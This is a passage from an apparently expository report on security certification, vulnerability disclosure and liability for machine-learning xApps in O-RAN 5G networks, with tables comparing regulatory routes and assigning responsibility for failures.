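| Purchase contract | Months | One operator, or several that agree on terms | High at large operators, often low at small ones |
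| O-RAN programme with NESAS | One to two years or more | Worldwide, but voluntary | High on radio networks; needs help with attacks on models |
| German-style certification duty | At least several months after a suitable SCAS exists | New critical components in one country's public 5G networks | High on security testing; depends on the SCAS for O-RAN detail |
| ITU-T X.2211 | Approval possible at a later meeting, then national adoption | Potentially worldwide, but voluntary | General AI security |
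| AI Act | December 2027 | EU, and only high-risk systems | General; depends on harmonised standards |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 for most duties | Most xApps sold in the EU | Strong on software flaws, weak on model behaviour |
| United States guidance | Final NIST profile after November 2026 | Federal agencies, with influence on others | High on O-RAN specifications; sets no robustness limits |

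Starting with legislation would probably produce a vague duty, because the routes with the widest legal reach are the least specific about resource blocks. It would be better for two or three large operators to first put a trial version of the test in their contracts and give WG11 the results. WG11 could then correct limits that were too easy or impossible to meet before any government made them compulsory.

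Waiting for operators to agree may not work, especially if a test would delay products they want, and suppliers have a strong voice in industry standards. A government could instead set a date after which controllers that serve emergency services need an independent robustness test, and leave WG11 to write the test. The deadline would put pressure on the industry without requiring legislators to decide how much error in queue length is acceptable.

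### When a certified controller fails

A certificate covers known tests, so researchers will eventually find attacks that defeat certified controllers, and they will need somewhere to report them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's public disclosure programme covers only flaws in its specifications and in the O-RAN Software Community's prototype software, so someone who finds a weakness in a commercial xApp has to report it to the supplier. The GSMA's disclosure programme covers flaws that affect the mobile industry more widely, and would suit a weakness shared by several suppliers' models.

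Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required suppliers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send national incident response teams and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

It is less clear when a model's mistake counts as a vulnerability. Almost any learned model fails if its inputs are false enough, and a supplier can't report every such input. A robustness test would provide a sensible boundary. If a controller is certified to tolerate errors of up to 20% in the queue length, and an attacker starves the URLLC slice with an error of 15%, the supplier should treat the failure as a vulnerability. If the attack needs an error of 60%, the failure is a known limitation, although an operator whose plausibility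 checks let such errors through still needs to know about it.

Repairs take longer than for ordinary software, because the supplier may have to retrain the model and run the full test again. To protect operators in the meantime, the supplier could tell them privately which limits to tighten or which earlier version to restore, and publish the exact disturbance only after they have acted. A universal disturbance needs particular care, because anyone with write access to the inputs could use a published copy immediately.

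The certification body should have a rule for this situation too. It could suspend the certificate for the affected version, or keep it valid only with stricter limits on commands. Withdrawing it immediately might do harm if operators then switched off hundreds of controllers at the same time. The laboratory should add the new attack to its private tests so that the next version is tested against it.

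### Who is liable?

The operator normally answers to customers first, because it sold them the service. Whether it can recover its losses from others depends on its contracts and the cause of the failure. The next table shows where a claim would most likely start.

| Cause of the failure | First party to examine |
|---|---|
| The delivered model contained a backdoor | xApp supplier |
| The xApp failed within its certified limits | xApp supplier |
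| Another xApp had write access to measurements it should only read | Integrator or operator, whoever set the permissions |
| The RIC passed on a command outside the permitted range | RIC supplier |
| The operator retrained the model and skipped the retest | Operator |
| A partner's cell sent false reports in a shared network | The partner that runs the cell |

Liability is least certain for the integrator, the company that combines products from several suppliers into a working network. If its contract covers only installation, it may not be responsible for an unsafe combination of xApps. If it promised a service level for the whole system, it may have to pay compensation first and then try to recover the money from the suppliers.

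A failure may have several causes, such as an xApp that is slightly too sensitive, permissions that are slightly too broad, and an operator that is slow to switch to the fallback. NSA and CISA warned in 2022 that it can be hard to identify which supplier must fix a problem in an open RAN, and that operators may be less likely to make security changes if coordination takes too much effort. The contract should therefore name one party to lead the repair, so that work can start before the companies settle who pays. It should also require logs of the reports, commands and model versions, because without them each company can plausibly blame another.

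A certificate doesn't transfer liability to the laboratory or the standards body. It can help a supplier show reasonable care, but this defence is weak if the supplier already knew of an attack that the test missed. An operator can use the certificate as evidence of careful purchasing, but not as an excuse for running the xApp outside the certified conditions.

New European product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product and let people harmed by a defect claim compensation without proving negligence. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A patient harmed because a defective xApp blocked an emergency message might have a claim against its supplier, although it could be hard to prove that the xApp caused the harm. An operator that only lost revenue would have to rely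 on its contract.
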